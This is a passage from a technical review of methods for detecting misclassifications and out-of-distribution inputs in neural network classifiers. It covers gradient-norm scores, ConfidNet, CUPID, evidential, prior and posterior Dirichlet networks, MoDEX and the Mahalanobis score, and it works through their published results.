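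For the last layer, a short derivation shows what the score measures. The layer computes each logit as z_k = Σⱼ W_kj h_j + b_k, where h is the feature vector. The derivative of −log p(ŷ) with respect to z_k is p_k − e_k, where p is the softmax output and e is the one-hot prediction, with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, the derivative for the weight W_kj is (p_k − e_k) h_j. Squaring all these derivatives, adding them up and taking the root gives

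norm of the gradient = |p − e| × |h|.

Suppose the features have length |h| = 5. A softmax output of (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) then gives a gradient norm of 0.63, and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) gives 3.24, so the score largely tracks softmax confidence. If we use sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean norms, the output factor is exactly 2 × (1 − MSP), which makes the link even closer.

The last-layer score can rank inputs differently from a pure output score only because it includes the feature length. If the confident prediction had |h| = 30, its gradient norm would be 3.77, and the score would rank it as more doubtful than the uncertain one. Including feature length improves error detection only if wrong predictions tend to have longer features than right ones of similar confidence, and the derivation doesn't show whether they do.

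Gradients of earlier layers also depend on the network's weights and activations, so they could add information. But backpropagation computes them from the same difference p − e, which approaches zero as the MSP approaches 1. The gradients of all layers shrink with it, so errors that the network makes with near-certainty are hard to detect from gradients.

### Ten small networks and 200,000 digits

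Oberdiek and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters. They randomly split 280,000 digits into 60,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing. They made ten such splits, trained a small network with three convolutional layers and one output layer on each, and averaged the results.

For unknown inputs, they used handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to small grey images, and uniform noise. This table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified digits from each group, with a single score and no meta-classifier:

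| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9782 | 0.8762 | 0.9913 | 0.9295 |
| Entropy of the softmax output | 0.9774 | 0.8844 | 0.9942 | 0.9352 |
| Euclidean norm of the gradient | 0.9778 | 0.8727 | 0.9834 | 0.9105 |
| Minimum of the gradient | 0.9778 | 0.8730 | 0.9832 | 0.9050 |

On misclassified digits, the MSP and the Euclidean norm differ by 0.0004, roughly the standard error of the MSP's average. A difference this small is expected from the last-layer formula. On unknown inputs, the gradient scores did slightly worse than entropy in every column.

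The meta-classifiers combined entropy with the gradient summaries of every layer. Some were logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. Another was a neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units. All were trained on the validation digits, where wrong predictions could be identified from the true labels.

None of the meta-classifiers beat the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on misclassified digits. The best logistic regression reached 0.9779 and the neural network only 0.9459. On letters, a logistic regression with a penalty that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero reached 0.8934, compared with 0.8762 for the MSP. Gradients from early layers improved the neural meta-classifier but not the logistic ones, which suggests that a weighted sum cannot capture any extra information in those layers.

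### Adding examples of unknown inputs

A meta-classifier trained only on digits may perform poorly on other inputs. The neural meta-classifier had an AUROC of just 0.56 on normal noise, whose pixel values follow a bell curve. Oberdiek and colleagues therefore added 200 images each of uniform noise, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot (characters from many alphabets), and labelled them all as wrong predictions. They call such examples "known unknowns". The test also included notMNIST, which contains letters in printed fonts.

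| Group to separate from right digits | MSP | Entropy | Meta-classifier, digits only | Meta-classifier, three unknown kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 0.9784 | 0.9774 | 0.9459 | 0.9668 |
| Omniglot, kind used in training | 0.9784 | 0.9805 | 0.9438 | 0.9784 |
| CIFAR-10, kind used in training | 0.9903 | 0.9924 | 0.8119 | 0.9909 |
| Uniform noise, kind used in training | 0.9387 | 0.9431 | 0.8677 | 0.9442 |
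| notMNIST, not used in training | 0.9524 | 0.9541 | 0.8590 | 0.9486 |
| Normal noise, not used in training | 0.9449 | 0.9436 | 0.5609 | 0.9817 |
| All unknown kinds together | 0.9583 | 0.9604 | 0.8055 | 0.9664 |

The paper's headline gain is 0.0081, from 0.9583 to 0.9664 in the last row. Three of the five kinds in that row were also in the meta-classifier's training set, but nearly all of the gain comes from normal noise, which was not. Across the five kinds, the meta-classifier's average lead over the MSP is 0.0078, and normal noise accounts for 0.0074 of it. The network probably responds to normal noise much as it does to uniform noise, so 200 examples of uniform noise may have been enough for the meta-classifier to recognize normal noise. On notMNIST, the other kind absent from training, the meta-classifier did slightly worse than the MSP.

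The meta-classifier also scored lower on the classifier's actual errors, with 0.9668 against 0.9784. How much the gradients contributed is unclear, because the experiment didn't include a meta-classifier given the same 600 extra images but only softmax outputs.

Some of the paper's AUPR values appear to be wrong. With misclassified digits as the positive class, two tables give 95.56 per cent for entropy and another gives 35.83. The higher figure is apparently a misprint, since the MSP has an almost identical AUROC and an AUPR of about 40 per cent. The gradient scores' values of about 95.3 in the same column probably contain the same mistake. On notMNIST, the paper gives an AUPR of 14.59 per cent for the MSP and 74.86 for entropy. Their AUROCs are again nearly equal, so 14.59 is also suspect. In the more plausible table, the meta-classifier with all three unknown kinds has an AUPR of 35.33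 per cent on misclassified digits, the lowest of the three.

### Other labels and the opposite sign

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replaced the predicted class with a label that marks every class as present, which no training image has. They reasoned that unfamiliar images would produce larger gradients because the network would have to learn new features for them, whereas for familiar images it would only have to connect known features to the new label. They computed the squared norm of the gradient for each set of weights and passed these values to a small neural network that classified inputs as familiar or unfamiliar.

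This detector reached an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.883 for the MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. But Lee and AlRegib trained it on 40 per cent of the same collections they tested it on, and a user rarely has labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up later. Their other test was to separate clean from corrupted photographs, so a detector scored better for flagging blurred images even when the classifier still got them right.

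Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, removed the trained detector. Their score, GradNorm, uses a target that gives every class the same probability, 1/C for C classes, and adds up the absolute values of the last layer's gradient. Repeating the chain-rule argument with this target gives

GradNorm = (Σⱼ |h_j|) × (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|).

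The output factor is 1.13 for the softmax output (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and 0.47 for (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so a large gradient here indicates a confident prediction. Huang and colleagues therefore interpret large gradients as a sign of familiar inputs, the opposite of how the two earlier papers interpret them.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, using photographs of plants, scenes and textures from classes outside ImageNet as unknowns. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863, against 0.793 for the MSP. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the familiar images, GradNorm accepted 55 per cent of the unknown ones and the MSP 77 per cent. They also rebuilt Lee and AlRegib's detector with random noise in place of the real unknowns, and it accepted about 15 percentage points more of the unknown images than GradNorm did.

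Huang and colleagues also computed the score with the predicted class as the target, much as Oberdiek and colleagues had. This version did far worse than GradNorm. On one set of scene photographs, the share of unknown images it failed to flag was 48 percentage points higher. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the missing information about the other classes.

The two formulas suggest another reason. In their measurements, familiar images had larger features and more confident outputs than unknown ones, so both factors that GradNorm multiplies rise with familiarity. When the target is the predicted class instead, the output factor is 2 × (1 − MSP), which falls with familiarity and partly cancels the rise in the feature factor.

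Gradients from deeper inside the network did not help either. The AUROC of 0.863 came from the last layer alone, while all layers together gave 0.811 and the earliest block gave 0.764. This counts against the original reason for using gradients, at least for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with this score.

### Is the gradient needed at all?

GradNorm is a product of feature size and softmax output, so calculating it doesn't require backpropagation. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) asked whether gradients contribute anything beyond such simpler quantities. They compared gradient scores with simpler ones on six pairings of digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet with the same four unknown sets.

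Energy, log Σ exp(z_k), is one of the simpler scores and is high when at least one logit is high. The table also includes ExGrad, a new score that averages the gradient norm over all labels, weighting each label by the probability the network assigns it. Its last-layer form is 2 × Σⱼ|h_j| × Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

| Score | Small images, mean AUROC | ImageNet, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.932 | 0.792 |
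| Distance of the softmax output from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm: that distance × feature size | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy × feature size | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |

On the small images, the output scores did best, and multiplying them by feature size made them worse. On ImageNet, feature size helped, and the product of feature size and energy beat GradNorm on all four unknown sets. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works because it combines features with outputs, not because it uses gradients.

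ExGrad's two factors move in opposite directions, like those of the 2018 score, but this explains only part of ExGrad's poor result on ImageNet. When Igoe and colleagues reversed the output factor so that both moved together, multiplying by feature size still lowered the AUROC from 0.799 to 0.748.

They also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that large gradients signal a need for new features. A network can fit an odd label for one image without learning anything general, so they added one training image per class to the loss. Any change to the weights then has to fit those images too. If the explanation were right, gradients from all layers would detect unknown inputs better than gradients from the last layer alone. Instead, the last layer did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.787 for all layers.

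Both papers studied only OOD detection. The formulas hold for any input, so a last-layer gradient score never contains information beyond the softmax output and the features. But they don't show whether feature size helps separate right from wrong predictions on familiar inputs. The only evidence on that here is the near-tie on EMNIST.

### Gradients for object detectors

In 2023, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues found that gradients did add information in object detection, where a network draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names each one. Their paper, *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, shares two authors with the 2018 paper. All the boxes depend on the same weights, so a gradient for the whole output does not show which box is doubtful. To score one box, they treat it as the only true object, remove from the output everything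 except boxes of the same class that overlap it sufficiently, and compute the gradient of the training loss.

They gave the gradient summaries to a meta-classifier made of many small decision trees and compared them with other inputs to the same kind of model. The AUROC measures how well it separates correct from false boxes, here for the detector YOLOv3 on two sets of everyday photographs and one of street scenes:

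| Information used | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own score, no meta-classifier | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.965 |
| All class probabilities | 0.938 | 0.829 | 0.971 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.976 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.969 | 0.890 | 0.980 |
| Gradients | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| Dropout, ensemble and box features | 0.977 | 0.911 | 0.986 |
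| The same plus gradients | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.987 |

Gradients did about as well as sampling and needed less computation than the ensemble. On KITTI, the program processed 35 images per second with last-layer gradients, 31 with dropout and 9 with the ensemble. Adding gradients to everything else combined improved the results slightly (last two rows). In a pedestrian detection test, with the threshold set so that the system missed about 100 of 1,152 people, the full combination produced about 250 fewer false alarms than the detector's own score, and the gradients accounted for roughly 100 of that reduction.

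Gradients may have helped here and not on digits because an object detector's loss also covers the position of the box and, in YOLOv3, whether there is an object at all, so its gradient contains more than class confidence. This explanation is plausible, but Riedlinger and colleagues did not test it separately.

Their theoretical argument is weaker support. They prove that wrong predictions have larger gradients on average if and only if gradient size correlates positively with the chance of error. This is close to a definition of a useful score, and they rely on experiments to show that the correlation exists. They also acknowledge that the gradient is small whenever the output is strongly peaked, whether or not the prediction is right.

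### Predicting the probability of the true class

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, by Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), introduced ConfidNet, a trained detector that uses the classifier's features rather than gradients. It learns to estimate the true-class probability, which is the softmax output for the correct class. Jaeger and colleagues used ConfidNet's score in their test of a risk guarantee.

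For the output (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the MSP is 0.9 whichever class is correct. The true-class probability is 0.9 if the first class is correct and 0.07 if the second is. A true-class probability above 0.5 guarantees that the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a true-class probability below 1/K guarantees that the prediction is wrong, because some other class must have a higher one. Between 1/K and 0.5, the prediction can be right or wrong.

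Computing this number requires the input's label, so ConfidNet estimates it for new inputs. ConfidNet consists of a few layers attached to a copy of the classifier's feature extractor, and it outputs a value between 0 and 1. The classifier stays fixed while ConfidNet is trained, so its predictions do not change. A follow-up paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve it.

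The accuracy of ConfidNet's guess is limited by the information in the features. Suppose 100 inputs have indistinguishable features and all get the softmax output above, and the classifier is right on 85 of them. If the second class is correct for the other 15, the average true-class probability is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.07, or about 0.78. A detector trained with squared error would learn to output about 0.78 for all 100. It would usefully rank the group lower than the MSP does, but it could not separate the 15 errors from the 85 correct predictions.

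Corbière and colleagues also tried training the network directly on whether each prediction was correct. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) kept the true-class probability as the target, but used it with networks that output a distribution over class probabilities.

### Few errors to learn from

A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors that can be used to train a second model to detect them. A network that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of its 50,000 training images makes only 50 mistakes on them. Those mistakes may also be unusual, since an image that the network still gets wrong after long training may have a wrong label. Holding out 5,000 images and classifying them at 95 per cent accuracy gives 250 errors that are more typical, but the classifier then cannot learn from those images.

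This shortage probably affected the EMNIST meta-classifiers. If the digit networks were 99 per cent accurate, they would misclassify about 200 of the 20,000 validation digits. Seven gradient summaries for each of four layers already make 28 inputs, so a flexible model can easily fit chance patterns in those 200 errors. The logistic regression results are consistent with overfitting, since the AUROC on misclassified digits was 0.948 without a penalty on the coefficients and at least 0.976 with one.

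Known unknowns supply additional negative examples, and they raised the neural meta-classifier's AUROC on misclassified digits from 0.946 to 0.967. Using the true-class probability as a graded target also eases the shortage of negative examples. If a right prediction has a true-class probability of 0.51, the detector can learn that the classifier was unsure, which the label "right" doesn't show. Object detectors hardly have this shortage. With a low threshold, Riedlinger and colleagues' networks proposed about 150 boxes per picture, far more than the number of objects in most street scenes.

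Having few errors also makes test results less precise. With 50 errors and thousands of correct predictions, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.90 can be as high as 0.042, which is larger than most differences between methods. In *X-MAP*, a study of spam and phishing filters, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested on half of their data instead of the usual fifth because misclassifications were so rare.

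X-MAP builds a profile of the classifier's correct predictions, which are plentiful, instead of learning from its errors. It works out how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision, groups the words into topics, and measures how far a message's topics differ from those of correctly classified messages. On text messages that a logistic regression had marked as spam, X-MAP detected false alarms with an AUROC of 0.976. On messages marked as legitimate, detectors based on the output probabilities tended to do better.

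One of those detectors, *DOCTOR* (2021) by Granese and colleagues, uses the softmax output to decide whether to accept or reject a prediction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it performed identically to two other detectors of this type. Like entropy, such a score ranks predictions exactly as the MSP does when there are two classes, so it can find errors better than the MSP only when there are three or more.

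### A plug-in module from 2026

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) attaches a small trainable module to a frozen classifier. The module takes the features from one layer and produces two scores, one for data uncertainty and one for model uncertainty.

For the data-uncertainty score, the module outputs a number s for each input, and training minimizes the average of

½ e^(−s) × (squared error) + ½ s.

The squared error is the squared distance between the class probabilities and the true one-hot label. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that the best s makes e^s equal the expected squared error. For the output (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the squared error is 0.016 if the first class is correct and 1.68 if the second is. This score is therefore a trained error detector much like ConfidNet, and it likewise depends on how many errors are available for training. It also resembles the 2018 gradient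 score, whose factor |p − e| uses the predicted class instead of the true one.

The model-uncertainty score needs no labels. The module learns to change the features as much as possible without changing the classifier's output. The score for a new input is how much the output moves when the module changes that input's features. Xu and Fan expect high scores for inputs near a decision boundary, where the output is sensitive, and for unfamiliar inputs, where the module makes abnormally large changes.

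Both scores were tested on the errors of networks that detect glaucoma in eye photographs or classify skin lesions. Rate-In is a version of Monte Carlo dropout that adjusts the dropout rates for each input.

| Score | Glaucoma, AUROC | Glaucoma, AURC | Skin lesions, AUROC | Skin lesions, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, data uncertainty | 0.870 | 0.018 | 0.769 | 0.067 |
| CUPID, model uncertainty | 0.769 | 0.034 | 0.855 | 0.047 |
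| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.027 | 0.829 | 0.076 |
| Rate-In | 0.815 | 0.024 | 0.846 | 0.048 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.829 | 0.025 | 0.793 | 0.096 |

CUPID has the best value in every column, but with a different score on each data set. Xu and Fan take this to mean that the main source of uncertainty is noise in the data for the glaucoma task and the model itself for the skin task. A clinic would have to know in advance which score to use, and the wrong one would perform worse than Rate-In. CUPID's lead on skin lesions is also small, at 0.009 in AUROC and 0.001 in AURC.

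The choice of score matters even more for photographs from other sources. On PAPILA, a glaucoma collection with lower contrast and redder tones, the model-uncertainty score separated the new photographs from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.877. The data-uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.379, worse than chance. The classifier may well be right on these shifted inputs, so the figures do not measure error detection.

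The main comparison includes neither the MSP nor an ensemble. The same frozen network already gives the MSP without extra computation, and leaving it out means the table can't show whether the module finds errors that the MSP would miss.

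## Networks that output a distribution over class probabilities, from 2018

CUPID attaches a module to a trained classifier to score data and model uncertainty separately. Since 2018, other researchers have instead changed the classifier's output so that a single pass gives both the class probabilities and a measure of how much evidence supports them.

### The Dirichlet distribution

A softmax output for three classes is a single point, such as (0.9, 0.07, 0.03). A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over all such points. It has one positive parameter per class, the concentrations α₁ to α_K, and its density is

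Dir(p | α) ∝ p₁^(α₁−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1).

If the concentrations α_k sum to α₀, the average probability of class k is p̂_k = α_k / α₀ and its variance is p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (α₀ + 1). The ratios between the concentrations therefore determine the prediction, and for fixed ratios, a larger sum clusters the distribution more tightly around it.

Concentrations behave like counts. Suppose an urn holds balls of three colours in unknown proportions. Concentrations of (1, 1, 1) make every set of proportions equally likely. After 20 draws of each colour, Bayes' theorem raises the concentrations to (21, 21, 21). The average probability of each colour is one third in both cases, but the standard deviation of each probability falls from 0.24 to 0.06.

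The softmax output of an ordinary classifier is the mean of a Dirichlet with concentrations α_k = exp(z_k), as Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. In the earlier invented example, the cat's logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give concentrations that add up to 9.0, and the bird's logits of −1 and −3 give a sum of 0.42. The cat has the much larger sum, although the bird has the higher MSP. But the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the mean, so training gives the sum no particular meaning.

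### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales directly train the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, using both known and unknown images. For a known image, the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the true class, with a sum chosen by the user. With three classes and a sum of 100, the target could be (98, 1, 1). For an unknown image, the target is the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1). The loss averages the KL divergence from target to output over each group of images and adds the two averages. The unknown images come from another data set or from a generator that produces examples near the edge of the known data.

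For an ambiguous image of a known kind, a prior network should output a Dirichlet distribution concentrated around equal class probabilities. Malinin and Gales tested this by adding strong noise to handwritten digits in both training and testing, then measuring how well two scores separated the digits from characters of other alphabets. The noise lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.584 for the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax output, but only from 1.000 to 0.998 for the differential entropy of the prior network's Dirichlet, which is highest when the Dirichlet is flat.

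On ordinary images, prior networks improved detection of unknown inputs much more than detection of errors. The table gives AUROC values with the MSP as the score. The MSP is averaged over passes for dropout and comes from the Dirichlet mean for the prior network.

| Network | Errors on digits | Errors on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
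| Ordinary | 0.980 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.875 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Prior network | 0.990 | 0.922 | 0.981 | 0.943 |

Malinin and Gales write that the prior network consistently outperforms the others at detecting misclassifications. On CIFAR-10, only the AUPR supports this. With errors as the positive class, it was 52.7 per cent for the prior network and 48.7 for the ordinary network. The prior network also made slightly more errors (8.5 per cent against 8.0), which raises the AUPR of even a random score by half a point. This explains only part of the four-point gain, so the prior network may rank its most doubtful predictions better, although its overall ranking is no better. Differential entropy was worse than the MSP at detecting CIFAR-10 errors, with an AUROC of 0.909.

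### Evidential networks

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, dispense with the unknown images. They replace the softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class, called its evidence, and set

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ α_k, u = K / S.

The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence at all and shrinks as the total grows. The scheme comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows belief to go to "any of these classes" as well as to a single class. The share of belief in class k is e_k / S, and these shares and u add up to 1. Three classes show how u differs from the prediction:

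| Evidence | Average class probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3/63 = 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The first row would be a suitable output for a blurred picture of a familiar kind of object, and the second for a kind of object absent from the training data. Softmax outputs of one third each would be the same in both cases. But u is a poor guide to errors. If the average probabilities are accurate, two thirds of predictions like the first row are wrong, compared with one sixth of predictions like the third. A system that accepted every input with u below 0.1 would accept the first and refer the third. The MSP of the average correctly ranks the third as more likely to be right than the first.

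For a one-hot label y, the training loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet,

Σ_k [(y_k − p̂_k)² + p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)],

plus a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. The penalty is the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet after removing the true class's evidence, and it reaches full strength over the first ten epochs. It teaches the network to withdraw misleading evidence on training images. That the network will also find no evidence in an unfamiliar image is a hope, since training includes no such image.

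Sensoy and colleagues trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. Their network's predictions on the unseen classes had higher entropy than those of dropout or an ensemble. However, they plotted entropy only for the unseen classes, so the plots do not show how well a threshold would separate unknown images from known ones. To test error detection, they plotted their own network's accuracy as they tightened the limit on u. Accuracy rose, but they plotted no curve for the MSP, so this does not show an improvement over it.

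### Posterior networks

Both designs let a network claim any amount of evidence for an input unlike anything in training. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, limit the total. Their network maps each input to a short feature vector z. For each class c, a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, estimates the density of the training features. The concentrations are

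α_c = 1 + N_c × density of class c at z,

where N_c is the number of training examples in the class. With 5,000 images per class and a density of 0.004 for each of three classes, the evidence is (20, 20, 20). Where all the densities are near zero, it is (0, 0, 0). A density integrates to one, so the evidence for a class integrates to N_c over the whole feature space. High evidence near the training data leaves little for anywhere else.

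Charpentier and colleagues also tested what happens to prior networks without suitable unknown images. They used the version from Malinin and Gales's follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), which swaps the two distributions in the divergence. The classifiers knew handwritten digits, and the score was the sum of concentrations. These are AUPR values with digits as the positive class:

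| Network | Unknown images in training | Against Japanese characters | Against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Random noise | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| Prior | Clothing | 78.1% | 100.0% |
| Posterior | None | 94.6% | 97.2% |

The prior network recognized clothing perfectly after training on clothing, but this helped less with other unknowns. The posterior network was reliable on both.

The posterior network had a much smaller advantage in detecting errors. With a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the MSP as the score, its AUPR with correct predictions as positives was 97.8 per cent, against 97.2 for dropout. A random score's AUPR equals the accuracy, so the posterior network also had a higher baseline (84.9 per cent against 82.8). Using the largest concentration as the score instead lowered its AUPR to 97.3. For detecting house numbers, the sum of concentrations gave an AUPR of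 77.7 per cent, while the spread of dropout's predictions gave 53.6. With a simpler network, though, the MSP detected house numbers about equally well for both methods (72.9 for dropout and 72.8 for the posterior network).

### Why labels do not teach model uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, object that a loss computed from labels gives a network no reason to report its model uncertainty faithfully. Labels are samples from the class probabilities, so a good loss can teach a network those probabilities. To learn a distribution over class probabilities in the same way, it would need samples of class probabilities, and a labelled data set contains none. (The members of an ensemble do supply them when someone distils the ensemble into a Dirichlet network.)

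Bengs and colleagues' main example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Suppose two tosses give one head and one tail. A learner that puts all its probability on a chance of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on each toss. A learner that spreads its probability evenly over every chance from 0 to 1 has an average squared error of 0.333. The difference of 0.083 is the variance of the second learner's distribution, the same quantity as the second term of the evidential loss. Certainty therefore gives the lower loss after two tosses as well as after two million. Bengs and colleagues prove that every convex loss averaged in this way, including cross-entropy, has the same flaw.

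A penalty for straying from the flat distribution prevents total certainty, but its weight λ then determines how much uncertainty remains. If h is the share of heads and the loss is logarithmic, their general formula gives the best concentrations as

1 + h/λ for heads and 1 + (1 − h)/λ for tails.

With equal heads and tails, λ = 1 gives (1.5, 1.5) and λ = 0.01 gives (51, 51). The number of tosses does not affect these values, because the penalty applies to every example and so grows in proportion to the data. A Bayesian prior counts only once, so an exact posterior starting from (1, 1) would reach (2, 2) after two evenly split tosses and (1001, 1001) after 2,000.

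Bengs and colleagues ask for two properties: uncertainty should fall on average as data accumulate, and the distribution should converge on the truth. They prove that the distribution fails to converge on the truth if λ is too large, and that uncertainty fails to fall on average if λ is too small. They acknowledge that their proofs may not cover some values in between. In the coin formula, though, no fixed λ works. Setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses N would recover the exact posterior, but then the user has supplied the uncertainty. This is harder for photographs because nobody knows how many training images count as tosses of the same coin. Posterior networks estimate this number from the feature density, so their uncertainty depends heavily on the architecture as well as the loss.

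In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend the critique to regression and count data. They define faithful uncertainty by a reference distribution that describes how the estimated probabilities would vary from one training set to another. Their theory and experiments indicate that evidential methods do not reproduce this distribution. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude that these methods quantify uncertainty poorly even where they succeed at practical tasks. They suggest accounting for model uncertainty, which improves results but requires more computation.

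Despite this critique, u can still be useful for OOD detection, which Jürgens and colleagues note requires only that the less familiar input get a higher uncertainty. A u of 0.05 should therefore not be read as an amount of knowledge, but it may still be useful when compared with a u of 1. The theory does not guarantee that this ranking will hold on a new kind of input, and it can become much less reliable, as it did for the prior network trained on clothing and tested on Japanese characters.

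### The courtroom model of 2026

Work on evidential networks has continued despite the critique. In *Courtroom Analogy*, Yoon and Kim (2026) replace the single Dirichlet with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets, one per class, and compare each to an advocate arguing for its class. All K Dirichlets share the same base concentrations α, and the k-th adds an extra amount τ_k to the concentration for class k. Their network, MoDEX, outputs α, the τ_k values and the mixture weights in one pass.

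Suppose there are two classes and the mixture has two equally weighted Dirichlet components, one for each class. Both start from shared concentrations of (1, 1), and each adds 8 to the concentration of its own class. The components then have concentrations of (9, 1) and (1, 9), with average probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The mixture predicts 0.5 for each class but has a peak near each corner, much like two dropout passes that favor different classes. A single Dirichlet with the same average and concentrations of at least 1 can only be flat or peaked in the middle. MoDEX measures model uncertainty as the total variance of the mixture, which here consists of 0.32 from the difference between the components' averages and 0.02 from the spread within each component.

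Yoon and Kim use the entropy of the average prediction, rather than this variance, to find errors. The table gives their AUPR values with correct predictions as positives. F-EDL is their earlier extension of evidential networks. The last column roughly adjusts for accuracy using (AUPR − accuracy) / (100 − accuracy), which is about 0 for a random score and 100 per cent for a perfect one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUPR | CIFAR-100, adjusted |
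|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.2% | 98.9% | 65.9% | 92.0% | 77% |
| Evidential network of 2018 | 88.5% | 98.7% | 45.9% | 91.3% | 84% |
| F-EDL | 91.2% | 99.1% | 69.4% | 94.0% | 80% |
| MoDEX | 92.5% | 99.2% | 75.9% | 96.2% | 84% |

MoDEX has the highest AUPR on both sets, but it is also the most accurate classifier. After the adjustment, its lead over the 2018 network on CIFAR-100 disappears. The adjustment may favor the older network, because a weak classifier makes many errors that are easy to spot. Still, the figures are better evidence that MoDEX classifies well than that it ranks its predictions well. Yoon and Kim took the baseline results from earlier papers, so differences in training may also affect the comparison. They used the MSP of an ordinary network as a baseline only for detecting corrupted images.

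The OOD results are easier to compare because every method is tested on the same mixture of known and unknown images. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and house numbers as the unknown images, MoDEX reached an AUPR of 91.6 per cent, compared with 82.3 for the 2018 evidential network and 78.4 for dropout. Its lead was smaller when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more similar to those in CIFAR-10. There MoDEX scored 89.3, compared with 87.1 for the evidential network and 85.4 for dropout.

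Yoon and Kim accept the critics' main point that labels alone cannot recover a true distribution over class probabilities. They write that MoDEX's model uncertainty is a signal produced by the model's structure. They compare MoDEX to methods that score an input by its distance from the training data in feature space, where the uncertainty also comes from modelling assumptions.

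## Distance and density in feature space, from 2018

A prediction may deserve less trust when the input's features lie far from those of the training images. Softmax confidence depends instead on the input's distance from the decision boundary, the border between two predicted classes, and an input can be far from both that border and the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) presents distance from the training data as a complement to distance from the boundary. Most distance-based scores need one network and one pass, so they require much less computation than an ensemble.

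### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a distance score for any trained softmax classifier:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature vector f(x) of each.
2. Compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their class means.
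3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean. The confidence score is minus the smallest of them:

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread in its direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

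Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link between Gaussian distributions and softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and shared covariance Σ, the logarithm of the density for class c is, up to a constant,

−½ f ᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

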